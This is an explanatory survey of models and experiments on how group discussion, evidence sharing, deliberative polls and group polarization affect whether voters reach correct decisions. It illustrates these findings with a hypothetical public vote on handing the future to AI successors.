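In the basic model, people are equally likely to share a source whichever side it favours. But people arguing about a vote usually favour one side and mention what supports it. Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, add that explaining one's evidence takes time and effort. In their model, people make this effort only when the group is about to decide against them, so those who already agree with the majority stay silent.

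Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, calculate how often discussion leads voters to the right option. They assume m items of evidence of equal weight, of which ℓ, more than half, favour the right option. Each voter starts with k items drawn at random and votes for the option that most of them support. Everyone sees the result. Voters in the minority then disclose every item they hold that supports their view and is not already public. Everyone takes these items into account and votes again. The process repeats until all agree or the minority has nothing left to disclose.

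Discussion can mislead a group when its members share only some of their evidence. For example, suppose five pieces of evidence favour the right option and four favour the wrong one, and three people hold three pieces each. Two of them each have two pieces for the right option and one for the wrong one, so the right option wins the first vote by two to one. The third person then discloses her two pieces for the wrong option, and nobody discloses any for the right one. The other two now each know of two pieces for the right option and three for the wrong one, so they change their minds and the group unanimously chooses the wrong option.

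Bauer and Haret prove a theorem about when this happens in large groups. They take k to be odd so that nobody starts with a tie. Suppose there are 100 items, 60 of them for the right option, and each voter starts with 39. Each voter has about a 95 percent chance of being right at the first vote, so the right option wins overwhelmingly. But in a large group, the mistaken 5 percent together hold all 40 items for the wrong option, and they disclose them all. No voter can have more than 39 items for the right option, so everyone switches. The discussion then ends because nobody disagrees. The 60 items for the right option stay private, though a typical voter holds about 23 of them.

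The same thing happens at every lower value of k. If voters start with more than 40 items, a few may keep their original opinion.

| Items each voter starts with | First vote | After dissenters disclose | Final result in a large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | right | wrong | wrong |
| more than 40, fewer than 65 | right | wrong | right |
| more than 68, fewer than 80 | right | right | right |
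| 80 or more | right | no dissenters | right |

In the second row, the majority first swings to the wrong option. But anyone who started with at least 41 items for the right option still favors it, because there are only 40 items against it. As a dissenter, she now discloses her evidence, which gives everyone else at least 41 items for the right option too, so one such person is enough to bring the whole group back. In the third row, the typical voter starts with enough evidence to keep her opinion, and in the last row, there are too few items for the wrong option to mislead anyone. The theorem does not settle what happens between 65 and 68.

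This recovery depends on the electorate being large. With 51 items each, about one voter in 49,000 starts with 41 or more for the right option, so a country would recover but a town meeting probably wouldn't. With 45 items each, only about one in 300 million does, so most countries would probably have no such voter. Just above 40 items, the recovery described by the theorem requires an electorate larger than any that exists. Bauer and Haret suspect that the range in which discussion does badly is the more realistic one, because people would have to look into a question very thoroughly to escape it.

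The result depends almost entirely on the majority staying silent. If both sides disclosed what they knew after the first vote, all 100 items would become public in a large group, everyone would count 60 against 40, and the right option would win unanimously. The majority wouldn't need to disclose everything. When voters start with 39 items each, the typical voter already holds 39 percent of the items that aren't public, so the right option keeps its majority if 28 of its 60 items become public. If voters start with only 9 items each, 39 of the 60 must become public.

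Simulations by Bauer and Haret support the same point. They varied how easily voters came across evidence for each side, while keeping the number of items each voter started with in the harmful range. When every item was equally easy to find, the group almost always ended up wrong. When evidence for the right option was somewhat harder to find, the group did well, because supporters of that option began as a minority and so were the ones who spoke.

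The timing of disclosure also affects the group's decision. In Ding and Pivato's model, if dissenters speak one at a time, each disclosing one item and then waiting for everyone to reconsider, the group reaches the decision it would have reached if everyone had known all the evidence. Their proof assumes that no two people hold the same evidence, that at least one person's own evidence is evenly balanced, and that the starting point meets a certain condition. If all dissenters speak at once, as in Bauer and Haret's model, Ding and Pivato can guarantee this result only when no more than four people have evidence that leans one way. In larger groups, simultaneous disclosures can shift the public evidence so far that the people who could correct it no longer disagree.

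These models probably exaggerate the danger for a national campaign. Opponents of AI succession probably wouldn't stop arguing because a poll showed them ahead, and voters can reject or discount what the other side tells them, which Bauer and Haret's voters cannot. But the side that is behind has more reason to speak, and most Americans seem to begin on the "no" side. A debate driven by dissent could therefore mislead them if "no" is correct, or help them if "yes" is. Requiring both sides to disclose their evidence would remove this asymmetry.

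### Learning whom to trust

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2016), in *Voting, deliberation and truth*, give a more favourable picture of discussion. Their model is inspired by the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors who have sat through the same trial argue until they agree. In the model, members hear no new evidence, but they learn from the discussion how reliable the others are and give more weight to the opinions of those who seem reliable.

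Each member has a fixed probability of judging correctly by herself, and her ability to estimate the others' probabilities ranges from 0 (random) to 1 (exact). After everyone votes, each member revises her opinion by Bayes' theorem, weighting each other vote by how reliable she thinks the voter is. The group votes again, with slightly better estimates of reliability, and continues until it agrees. This procedure addresses the second failure, the neglect of differences in what voters know. If one person who is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with five who are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote sides with the five, but the one should outweigh them. Her vote changes the odds by a factor of 9, while theirs together change the odds by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6.

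If all members are equally reliable, better than chance and good at recognizing this, discussion turns the initial majority view into a consensus, whether or not it is right, and is exactly as accurate as an immediate vote. Discussion can be more accurate when members differ in reliability. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad simulated groups in which two thirds of the members were right 60 percent of the time and the rest 75 percent. Discussion was more accurate than an immediate vote if members' initial ability to judge one another's reliability was above 0.6 in groups of 15, 0.5 in groups of 27 and 0.4 in groups of 33. Below these levels, members gave weight to the wrong people and an immediate vote was more accurate.

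The advantage is greatest in small and medium-sized groups. It shrinks as groups grow, since voting and discussion both become nearly certain to find the truth. That near certainty depends on votes remaining independent in every round, an assumption Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call questionable as a description of real deliberation. By the second round, each vote reflects everyone else's first-round votes. Members who treat these later votes as new evidence count the same opinions again, which is another form of overcounting. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad offer the model as a standard for judging actual discussions. It shows what a group could gain by recognizing its more reliable members, but not how often groups recognize them.

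### Whether real groups share what one member knows

Pooling evidence requires people to mention things that the others haven't heard. Psychologists test whether people do this with "hidden profiles". In these tasks, the evidence that everyone has favours one option, but another is best, which members can see only by combining what each of them alone knows.

Stasser and Titus (1985) began this line of research with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a group of three must choose between A and B. Seven equally convincing items of information favour A and four favour B. All three members know the four items for B and one of the items for A. Each member also knows two of the other six items for A, which no one else in the group knows. Every member therefore has three items for A and four for B, and prefers B.

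In principle discussion should correct this, because anything new that anyone learns from it favours A. But an item that three people know has three chances of coming up. If each person mentions each item she knows with probability 0.3, an item known to all comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, and an item known to one person with probability 0.3. On average the group hears about 2.5 items for A and 2.6 for B. A perfect reasoner would ignore repeats of what she already knew and add only the new items, giving her an average of 4.2 items for A against 4 for B, which is barely enough to change her mind. Someone who treats familiar points as further support for B would become more confident in the wrong option. Stasser and Titus expect a second bias to add to the problem, since people are more likely to recall and mention evidence for the option they already prefer.

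To test this, Stasser and Titus asked students at Miami University, in groups of four, to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Seventy-two students read the complete profiles. Another 84 each read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. They also read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members of each group still had the complete profiles. For another 72 students, Stasser and Titus hid A's good points in the same way but distributed the bad points of B and C so that members would disagree about which of those two was better, because they thought disagreement might lead to a more thorough exchange.

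The groups with incomplete profiles could have combined them into complete ones, but they tended to choose the candidate whom a plurality of members had initially preferred. Stasser and Titus also tested what members remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion, and found that the discussion tended to perpetuate members' distorted impressions.

Many later experiments have had similar results. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 hidden-profile studies conducted over 25 years. According to the summary in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, it found that groups often fail to share members' specialist information and tend to stay with the option most members preferred beforehand. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, give several reasons for such failures. Groups spend too much time on what everyone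 knows, members have more information than they can remember, and they remember best what supports their first impression.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave every member half of the information and divided the other half evenly among the three. The groups talked more about the information everyone had, but they made better decisions only when they discussed more of the information that just one member had been given.

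These results count against the optimistic settings of the sharing models, in which people contribute most of what they know. They also show the danger of initial agreement, which is especially clear in Bauer and Haret's model. Everyone in the three-person example begins by preferring B, so under that model's rules there would be no discussion, because no one dissents.

The experiments don't show how often real questions have this structure. Researchers build hidden profiles so that first impressions are wrong, and groups do much better when the evidence each member starts with favors the right answer. Stasser and Titus also chose a question with low demonstrability, meaning that someone who finds the best answer has no accepted way to prove it to the others. AI succession has both features to some degree. Most voters would know the same few stories about AI, while only a few engineers might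 know the most important facts about how the successors behave, and no proof would settle whether humans should give way to them. A national debate does have an advantage over four students in a room because it includes journalists, whose job is to find people who know something that nobody else does.

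## What deliberative polls show about knowledge and opinion

Hidden-profile experiments have a correct answer, but the question is invented and nothing depends on it. In deliberative polls, ordinary citizens spend days on real policies. Researchers can measure what participants learn and how their opinions move, but without a known correct answer, they can't check whether the new opinions are closer to the truth.

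James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised deliberative polling in 1988. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. It aims to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly.

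### From recruitment to the final survey

The best-known recent example is America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters from a national panel, and a control group of 844.
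2. Before seeing any materials, everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.
3. Participants received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it for accuracy and balance.
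4. The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators, who had learned to hide their own views, took each group through the arguments in the briefing and asked for others.
5. Each group agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. These sessions alternated with the group discussions, and each lasted 90 minutes.
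6. Before going home, 523 participants filled in the same questionnaire again, in confidence. The control group also answered it a second time, without any briefing or organised discussion.

Nobody voted during the weekend, even by a show of hands, and the groups did not have to agree on anything. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, usually produces joint recommendations.

The control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, because of the news or because people sometimes answer the same question differently. But participants received both the briefing and the discussion, so a difference between the two groups is the combined effect of both.

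### What people learn

Some of the largest experiments on knowledge concern voters who read a mini-public's conclusions. Oregon set up the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009. A panel of 20 to 24 voters spends four or five days on a ballot measure, hears experts on both sides, and writes a one-page statement that the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet. Four other states have tried the same design.

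In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) pooled experiments on 13 of these panels, with 10,872 registered voters who had not yet voted. The experiments randomly assigned them to read the panel's statement, the official voter guide, or nothing. Everyone then judged factual claims about the measure as true or false and reported how sure they were.

People who read the statement knew more than those who didn't. The share of answers that were both confident and correct was about ten percentage points higher for readers among white respondents, and about seven points higher among Hispanic respondents. People with little education or little interest in politics gained as much as anyone else.

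The respondents in these experiments had not deliberated, so the experiments measured learning by reading. The quiz took its claims from the statement, so it tested whether people had absorbed a page they had just seen. Most of the ballot measures raised technical rather than moral questions. A statement that every voter receives is also a shared cue. If a panel on AI succession wrongly reported that the successors had passed an honesty test, readers might absorb that claim as easily as a true one.

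The evidence on people who deliberate themselves is more mixed. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) reviews earlier work and reports that after a deliberative poll, more participants can usually answer some of the factual questions but not others. In a few cases, participants knew less afterward than before.

Learning facts may also have little to do with changing one's mind. Westwood analysed the transcripts of a 2004 online deliberative poll in which 264 people in 15 groups discussed the Iraq war, trade and other national issues. Human coders recorded whom each remark addressed and how well the speaker justified it. Gains in knowledge did not predict a change of opinion. However, on all four issues in the main analysis, participants who received more justified arguments from peers to their left moved further left, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point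 scale for each such argument. Arguments from peers to their right had smaller effects, on three of the four issues.

Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. A participant who starts at the conservative end has more peers to her left, so she is likely to hear more from them. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a milder one next time, whatever they have heard. Westwood's model controls for how far each person started from the middle of her group, but not for the direction.

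Westwood suggests that knowledge mattered so little because the issues were familiar and partisan. Many other deliberative polls concern obscure policies, on which participants have more to learn. AI succession shares features of both, since most voters would arrive with strong feelings and a few stories about AI but little idea of how researchers test whether a system keeps its promises.

### How opinions change, and for how long

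Opinions changed a great deal in Dallas. Democrats and Republicans started out sharply opposed on 26 of the 47 proposals. Each party had a majority on its own side, and at least 15 percent of its members gave the most extreme answer possible. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer together on 22 of the 26. The control group barely changed. Participants' feelings towards the other party also warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale.

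| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Lower the corporate tax rate | 2.50 | 1.57 | 5.77 | 3.45 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |

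The parties usually moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. They did so in every row of the table, and the party with further to go moved more. Across all 26 proposals, they moved in the same direction on 19, and the party with further to go moved more on 17 of those, although some of the shifts are tiny. If they had merely compromised, they would have moved in opposite directions. One would expect shared movement if both had learned something, but also if the same slanted material had swayed both.

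Most of the changes in policy views did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average participant went from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, the average rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. After accounting for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have disappeared.

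Political engagement lasted longer. Ten months later, participants followed the presidential campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although this knowledge had not increased during the weekend. Shortly before the 2020 election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Some of that gap probably existed before the deliberation, because the participants were already slightly more liberal than the controls. Fishkin and colleagues allowed for this by predicting each participant's vote from their answers to the first survey. Biden still did better than predicted, mainly among people with moderately liberal views.

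Fishkin and colleagues argue that changes in opinion that fade don't undermine a deliberative poll, because its purpose is to advise on a decision while the arguments are fresh. But for a vote that could permanently hand over the future, the timing might decide the result. If people drifted back toward their earlier opinions because they forgot good arguments, the vote should follow soon after the discussion. If they drifted back because the other participants no longer influenced them, it would be safer to wait. The follow-up surveys can't distinguish these explanations, and the election campaign in between could also have changed people's minds.

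### Whether participants conform

If participants changed their opinions to fit in with their group, their errors would become correlated. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn looked for signs of this in 2022, using 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

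Luskin and colleagues contrast two ways discussion changes minds. The first is social pressure. Because people want approval and avoid open disagreement, opinions within a group should converge, and the group's average should move further towards the side it already favours. Confident and privileged members should also pull others towards their views. The second is weighing the merits of the arguments. If people change their minds this way, there is no obvious reason to expect any of these patterns.

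For each pair, they placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

homogenization = s₁ − s₂

polarization = (mean₂ − mean₁) if the group began above 0.5, and (mean₁ − mean₂) if it began below

where s is the standard deviation of opinions within the group, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for before and after discussion. Positive numbers are the worrying ones. They also measured whether each group moved towards the initial views of its male, better-educated or richer members.

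The spread of opinions fell in 59.5 percent of pairs, but the average fall was only 0.013. If two people at opposite ends of the scale in a group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale towards the average, the spread would fall by slightly more than that. Only 45.4 percent of pairs moved towards the nearer extreme, and the average movement was slightly away from it. Groups moved towards the views of their advantaged members a little less than half the time.

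Individual participants' answers changed by an average of 0.20, a fifth of the scale, and the whole sample's average moved by 0.09 on a typical issue. Luskin and colleagues infer that people mostly weighed the merits, since widespread conformity would have left clear traces within the groups.

The polls are strong evidence against conformity within groups but weaker evidence that participants weighed the merits, because the second conclusion depends on how careful weighing would change the spread of opinions. Luskin and colleagues reason that before a poll, partisan media drive people's opinions apart, while inattention keeps them near the middle. Careful thought should undo both effects. If the two are about equally strong, it should reduce the spread in about half the cases and increase it in the other half. They call this balance their safest guess, but they have not measured it. Random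 changes in how people answer would also leave the average spread about the same, and would account for some of the individual changes.

The results may also depend on the polls' design. Luskin and colleagues credit three features: participants don't make a joint decision, they don't announce their final opinions, and chance puts people with different views in the same group. A national campaign would have a secret ballot, but people would choose whom to talk to and many would declare their side. Groups without these features can behave differently, as like-minded groups did in an experiment in Colorado.

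### Who changes places with whom

A fall in the spread of opinions can come about in different ways. Suppose three people rate a plan 2, 5 and 8. If their ratings become 4, 5 and 6, everyone has kept her place and merely drifted towards the average. If they become 6, 5 and 4, the spread is just as small, but the former opponent is now the strongest supporter. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, distinguish these cases with a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). It compares every possible pair of participants:

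τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

In the example, τ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll was about safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries, with a control group of 1,094. Participants changed places more than controls did on 41 of 44 questions in the AI poll and 69 of 71 in the earlier one. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions, because a group that only moved together would have kept its order.

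The effect is consistent but small. The median τ in the AI poll was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Since the share of pairs that swap is (1 − τ)/2, about 34 percent of pairs of people swapped order among participants and about 31 percent among controls. Most of the reordering therefore happens without deliberation, because people's survey answers are unstable. Confusion could also reorder people, but it would normally widen the spread of answers, and in the AI poll the spread usually narrowed.

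This narrowing happened across the whole sample, whereas Luskin and colleagues looked within small groups. Among participants, variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell on 40 of the 44 AI questions, with a median fall of 9.3 percent. It also fell on nearly all of them among controls, with a median fall of 5.8 percent. In the poll on virtual worlds, however, variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions among participants, but on only two among controls. Deliberation can evidently increase disagreement on some subjects and reduce it on others.

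Goyal and colleagues studied what changed people's opinions at a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges. GPT-4, a language model, rated 6,232 statements for novelty and how well they were justified, and a related model rated how far each supported the proposal under discussion. Groups moved towards the side that their discussion favoured. An increase of one point in average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points on the 0-to-10 opinion scale. For members who said nothing about a proposal, the same increase was associated with a shift of 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but novelty did not strengthen it.

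These findings are less reassuring than they first seem. A statement earned a high score for justification if it included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can mislead. In the pooling models of Dietrich and Spiekermann, only evidence that a listener hasn't already taken into account should change her mind. If novelty makes no difference, people are being persuaded by something other than new evidence. One speaker can also influence everyone in the room, including the silent members. But the event had no control group, and reading the briefing could have shaped both what people said and their final opinions.

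### Public deliberations on AI

Members of the public have deliberated about AI in several forums, mostly about how to use and regulate it. In the largest recent poll, in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

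Participants in two earlier forums on chatbots and agents reached a similar conclusion. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that people were open to many uses of AI chatbots as long as they were properly informed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 Americans and a separate group of 52 Coloradans deliberated in October 2025 about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerns algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

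In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents deliberated for four days and produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* lists privacy, transparency and meaningful human control as the proposals' main themes. In an accompanying survey, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, but only 10 percent trusted technology companies. In Edinburgh, 99 people from government, business, universities and the wider public met for a day in spring 2026. They were not randomly selected, but the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes how their report led to a call for a randomly selected citizens' assembly.

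Judging by their stated subjects, none of these events asked whether AI should replace or rule humans, and no title in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* mentions superintelligence. The subject does come up in smaller conversations, such as Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, where one speaker calls for a way to prevent disaster before AI becomes superintelligent, since people may be unable to stop it. But that remark doesn't show what a representative sample would think after deliberating.

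The conclusions about everyday AI don't carry over easily to succession. Participants accepted riskier uses provided a person could still approve or refuse what the system did, and a full handover would remove that condition. The same people might therefore vote against succession, but nobody asked them about it or gave them the arguments for it.

### Errors that every group shares

The choice of questions can influence all participants at once. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see most value in them. Both questions assume that people should use agents. Meta and five other companies collaborated on the forum, although civil-society groups and academics checked the briefing. Every group in such a poll starts from the same questions, reads the same briefing and hears the same experts, so a mistake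 in any of these can lead all the groups to make the same error.

The usual measures would not detect this. Suppose that "no" is the correct vote on a succession plan, and that participants rate their support for "no" from 0 to 10. The ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and everyone above 5 votes no, so about 60 percent vote correctly. If the briefing overstates how well scientists can detect consciousness in machines, and this lowers everyone's rating by one point, only about 40 percent vote correctly. A large electorate that deliberated this way would almost certainly choose the wrong option.

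Yet the spread within every group is the same as before, so homogenization is zero. Most groups have moved from just above the midpoint to just below it, which counts as moderation. Kendall's τ is unaffected by a shift that moves everyone equally, so it would reflect only reshuffling from other causes. A one-point shift is realistic, since the average shift in the 21 polls was 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.9 here. We can't tell from those polls how many of the shifts were improvements. Luskin and colleagues believe that deliberation brings people closer to their full-consideration attitudes, the views they would hold with unlimited information and thought, but they acknowledge that nobody can observe these attitudes.

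Many of the researchers also have a stake in the method. Fishkin helped write both studies of America in One Room and the analysis of 21 polls. Gelauff and Goel, who helped write *Beyond Polarization*, worked with him on the official report on the 2023 AI forum, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), published through Stanford. These ties are a reason to look closely at interpretive choices, such as treating an even split between rising and falling spread as a sign of good deliberation. They don't make the findings wrong, and Luskin and colleagues have released their data for others to check.

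Fishkin and his colleagues have a good reply to the worry about shared briefings. A slanted claim in America in One Room would have had to get past advisers from both sides, rival experts, neutral fact-checkers and several hundred citizens with experiences of their own. Opinions moved left on immigration but right on the economy, which is hard to explain by a single political bias. And in earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the briefing evidently doesn't dictate what people think.

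That last point is weaker than it looks, because moderators take each group through the briefing's arguments, and this discussion could make a slanted briefing more persuasive. The other points are stronger, and Fishkin can add that successful learning also produces a common shift, since people who all learn the same important fact should move in the same direction. Voters who stayed at home would not be independent either, because many of them get their opinions from the same few partisan sources. A deliberative poll makes them hear the other side, so it may remove more shared errors than it adds.

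This defence works best when someone in the process knows about the error and has a reason to expose it. On immigration or taxes, each side has experts who look for mistakes in the other side's case. On AI succession, supporters and opponents might both rely on the same flawed test of whether the successors are conscious. Even a perfectly balanced briefing would then pass the flaw on to everyone. Organisers could give different groups different briefings, which would at least show how much the conclusions depend on the briefing. Fishkin and colleagues offer the method mainly as a way to clarify what the public wants, and leave the argument that deliberation finds the truth to theorists such as Landemore.

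## When discussion pushes groups further in the direction they lean

Deliberative polls bring together people who disagree, brief them and never ask them to reach a common view, but most political conversation takes place among friends, colleagues and online acquaintances who already think alike. Discussion among like-minded people often moves the group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned, so that a group mildly against a plan ends up firmly against it. Psychologists call this group polarization. In everyday use, polarization means two camps moving apart, which group polarization can also cause if the camps talk only among themselves.

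In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the finding applies to juries, political parties, university faculties and internet forums, and that it poses a problem for democratic theory. He saw little reason to be confident that discussion improves people's decisions if it mostly pushes them further in the direction they already lean.

### Lopsided arguments and social comparison

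There are two main explanations. One is that a like-minded group hears a lopsided set of arguments.

Suppose six people know 18 arguments about a succession plan, nine against it and nine for it. All the arguments are equally strong, and each doubles the odds in favour of its side. Three of the six lean towards "no". Each of them knows two arguments against the plan and one for it, and no two know the same argument. Starting from even odds, each puts the odds that "no" is right at 2 to 1, or 67 percent confidence. When the three meet and share everything, each knows six arguments against and three for, so the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent confidence.

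The other three people lean towards "yes" in the same way, so after their own meeting they are 89 percent confident that "yes" is right. If all six had met, they would have counted nine arguments on each side and been 50 percent confident.

The members in this example count correctly, but they mistakenly treat the arguments in the room as a fair sample of the arguments that exist, when the group formed because its members already agreed. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) describes this explanation and adds that members don't notice the slant. If three people with the same view had met by chance, growing more confident would be reasonable, since they would have learned that others had reached the same conclusion for separate reasons.

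The extra confidence also makes people harder to correct. Suppose an engineer publishes a report in favour of the plan that is as strong as two of these arguments. Before the meeting, each "no" voter put the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of "no". The report would have shifted them to 2 to 1 against and changed her mind. After the meeting, she puts the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of "no". The report only lowers them to 2 to 1, so she still votes no.

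The other explanation is that people compare themselves with one another. A woman who thinks of herself as cautious about AI might rate a succession plan 3 out of 10, expecting most people to say 5. In the discussion she finds that everyone else says 2 or 3. If she wants the others' approval, or wants to keep seeing herself as unusually cautious, she may move to 1 because she has learned where they stand, even though no argument has changed her mind.

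The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Opposing arguments from outside would help a group that has heard mostly one side, but they would do less for someone who is trying to fit in. A secret ballot lets a voter who only pretended to agree with her friends vote for what she believes, but it doesn't help if the arguments persuaded her.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The best-known political experiment on group polarization took place in Colorado. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and divided them into ten groups, each drawn from only one of the cities. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples for 15 minutes each, and were told to seek a consensus. Participants also gave their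 individual opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

On a scale where 10 was the most liberal answer, the average in the liberal groups rose from 8.07 to 8.50, and the average in the conservative groups fell from 3.48 to 2.26. The gap between the cities grew from about 4.6 points to 6.2. Individual opinions became more extreme in 26 of the 30 discussions. Opinions within each group also became more alike, with the median spread falling from 1.17 to 0.69. In the 21 deliberative polls described earlier, the spread within groups barely changed.

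These shifts appeared in the anonymous answers, so they were more than a show of agreement. Unstable survey responses are also unlikely to explain them, because instability tends to pull extreme answers back towards the middle. But the sample was small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the movement came from arguments and how much from comparison.

The most troubling result for a national vote is that groups in the same city became more alike after discussion, even though they never met. They presumably started with similar leanings and drew on similar arguments. Conformity within small, closed groups does little harm to a large electorate by itself, but it becomes harmful when separate groups move the same way for the same reason. The Colorado study is direct evidence that discussion can align opinions in this way, which leads groups to make the same error if the shared opinion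 is mistaken.

### Groups that did not polarize

An experiment in Turku, Finland, in 2012 had a different result. Researchers surveyed a random sample of residents about immigration and invited people with clear views to take part. They assigned some of the 207 participants to groups whose members all leaned the same way and others to groups of four supporters and four opponents of immigration. Every group had a factual briefing, a moderator, and instructions to justify their opinions and stay open to those of others.

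Opponents of immigration who talked only to other opponents became more favourable to it rather than more opposed. On a scale from 0 to 14, with higher numbers more favourable, their average rose from 5.05 to 5.72, and it reached 6.15 three weeks later. Opponents in mixed groups moved much further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in mixed groups did not change their views, while those in like-minded groups became slightly more extreme.

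Opponents in the control group, who only filled in surveys, also became more favourable to immigration, by 0.49 points, so talking to other opponents may have added little. Supporters in the control group became less favourable by about the same amount, so the before-and-after figures understate how much supporters polarized when they talked among themselves. Relative to the control group, all four kinds of participant became more favourable.

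The Turku experiment, usually cited in favor of deliberation, shows that like-minded groups need not become more extreme. But 20 of its 26 groups moved in the same direction, and a shared shift doesn't cancel out in a vote, even when it counts as moderation. Participants' average score on a quiz about immigration rose from 43 to 63 percent, but opponents of immigration who learned more did not change their opinions more. Some participants may have given the answers they thought respectable, although the surveys were anonymous and the opinions of opponents in like-minded groups kept shifting after they went home.

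In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (2017), Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues found that participants who became more extreme had similar social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles to those who became more moderate. They also dispute the common assumption that moderation is a good result of deliberation and polarization a suspicious one. They have a point, since a group that already leans towards the truth ought to become more confident as it learns more.

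In June 2010, AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 US cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. Participants sat at 339 randomly assigned tables, so some tables happened to be much more liberal or conservative than others. People moved towards the leaning of their table, but the shift was not especially large among those who already shared that leaning. A similar event on health care in California in 2007 produced the same pattern.

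This rules out a runaway effect among like-minded people, but steady influence in the direction a table already leans could still move a conservative table further right. People at the same table also tended to change their minds together on particular policies, such as cutting defence spending. With about ten people at each table and random seating, such influence would do little damage to a national vote.

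In a laboratory experiment reported in *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025), people decided how much money to keep and how much to give away, first alone, then in a group, then alone again. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a later account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports 216 participants and identifies the recipient as a local refugee organisation. Even groups made up entirely of selfish people behaved less selfishly than their members had alone, and selfish people in mixed groups moderated still more. But the effect disappeared when people decided alone again.

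A voter in a polling booth also decides alone. Unlike in Colorado, the change from discussion in this experiment didn't last in private. Jachimowicz and Puppe suspect that social norms influenced the groups, partly because they tended to decide unanimously even when the voting rule didn't require it.

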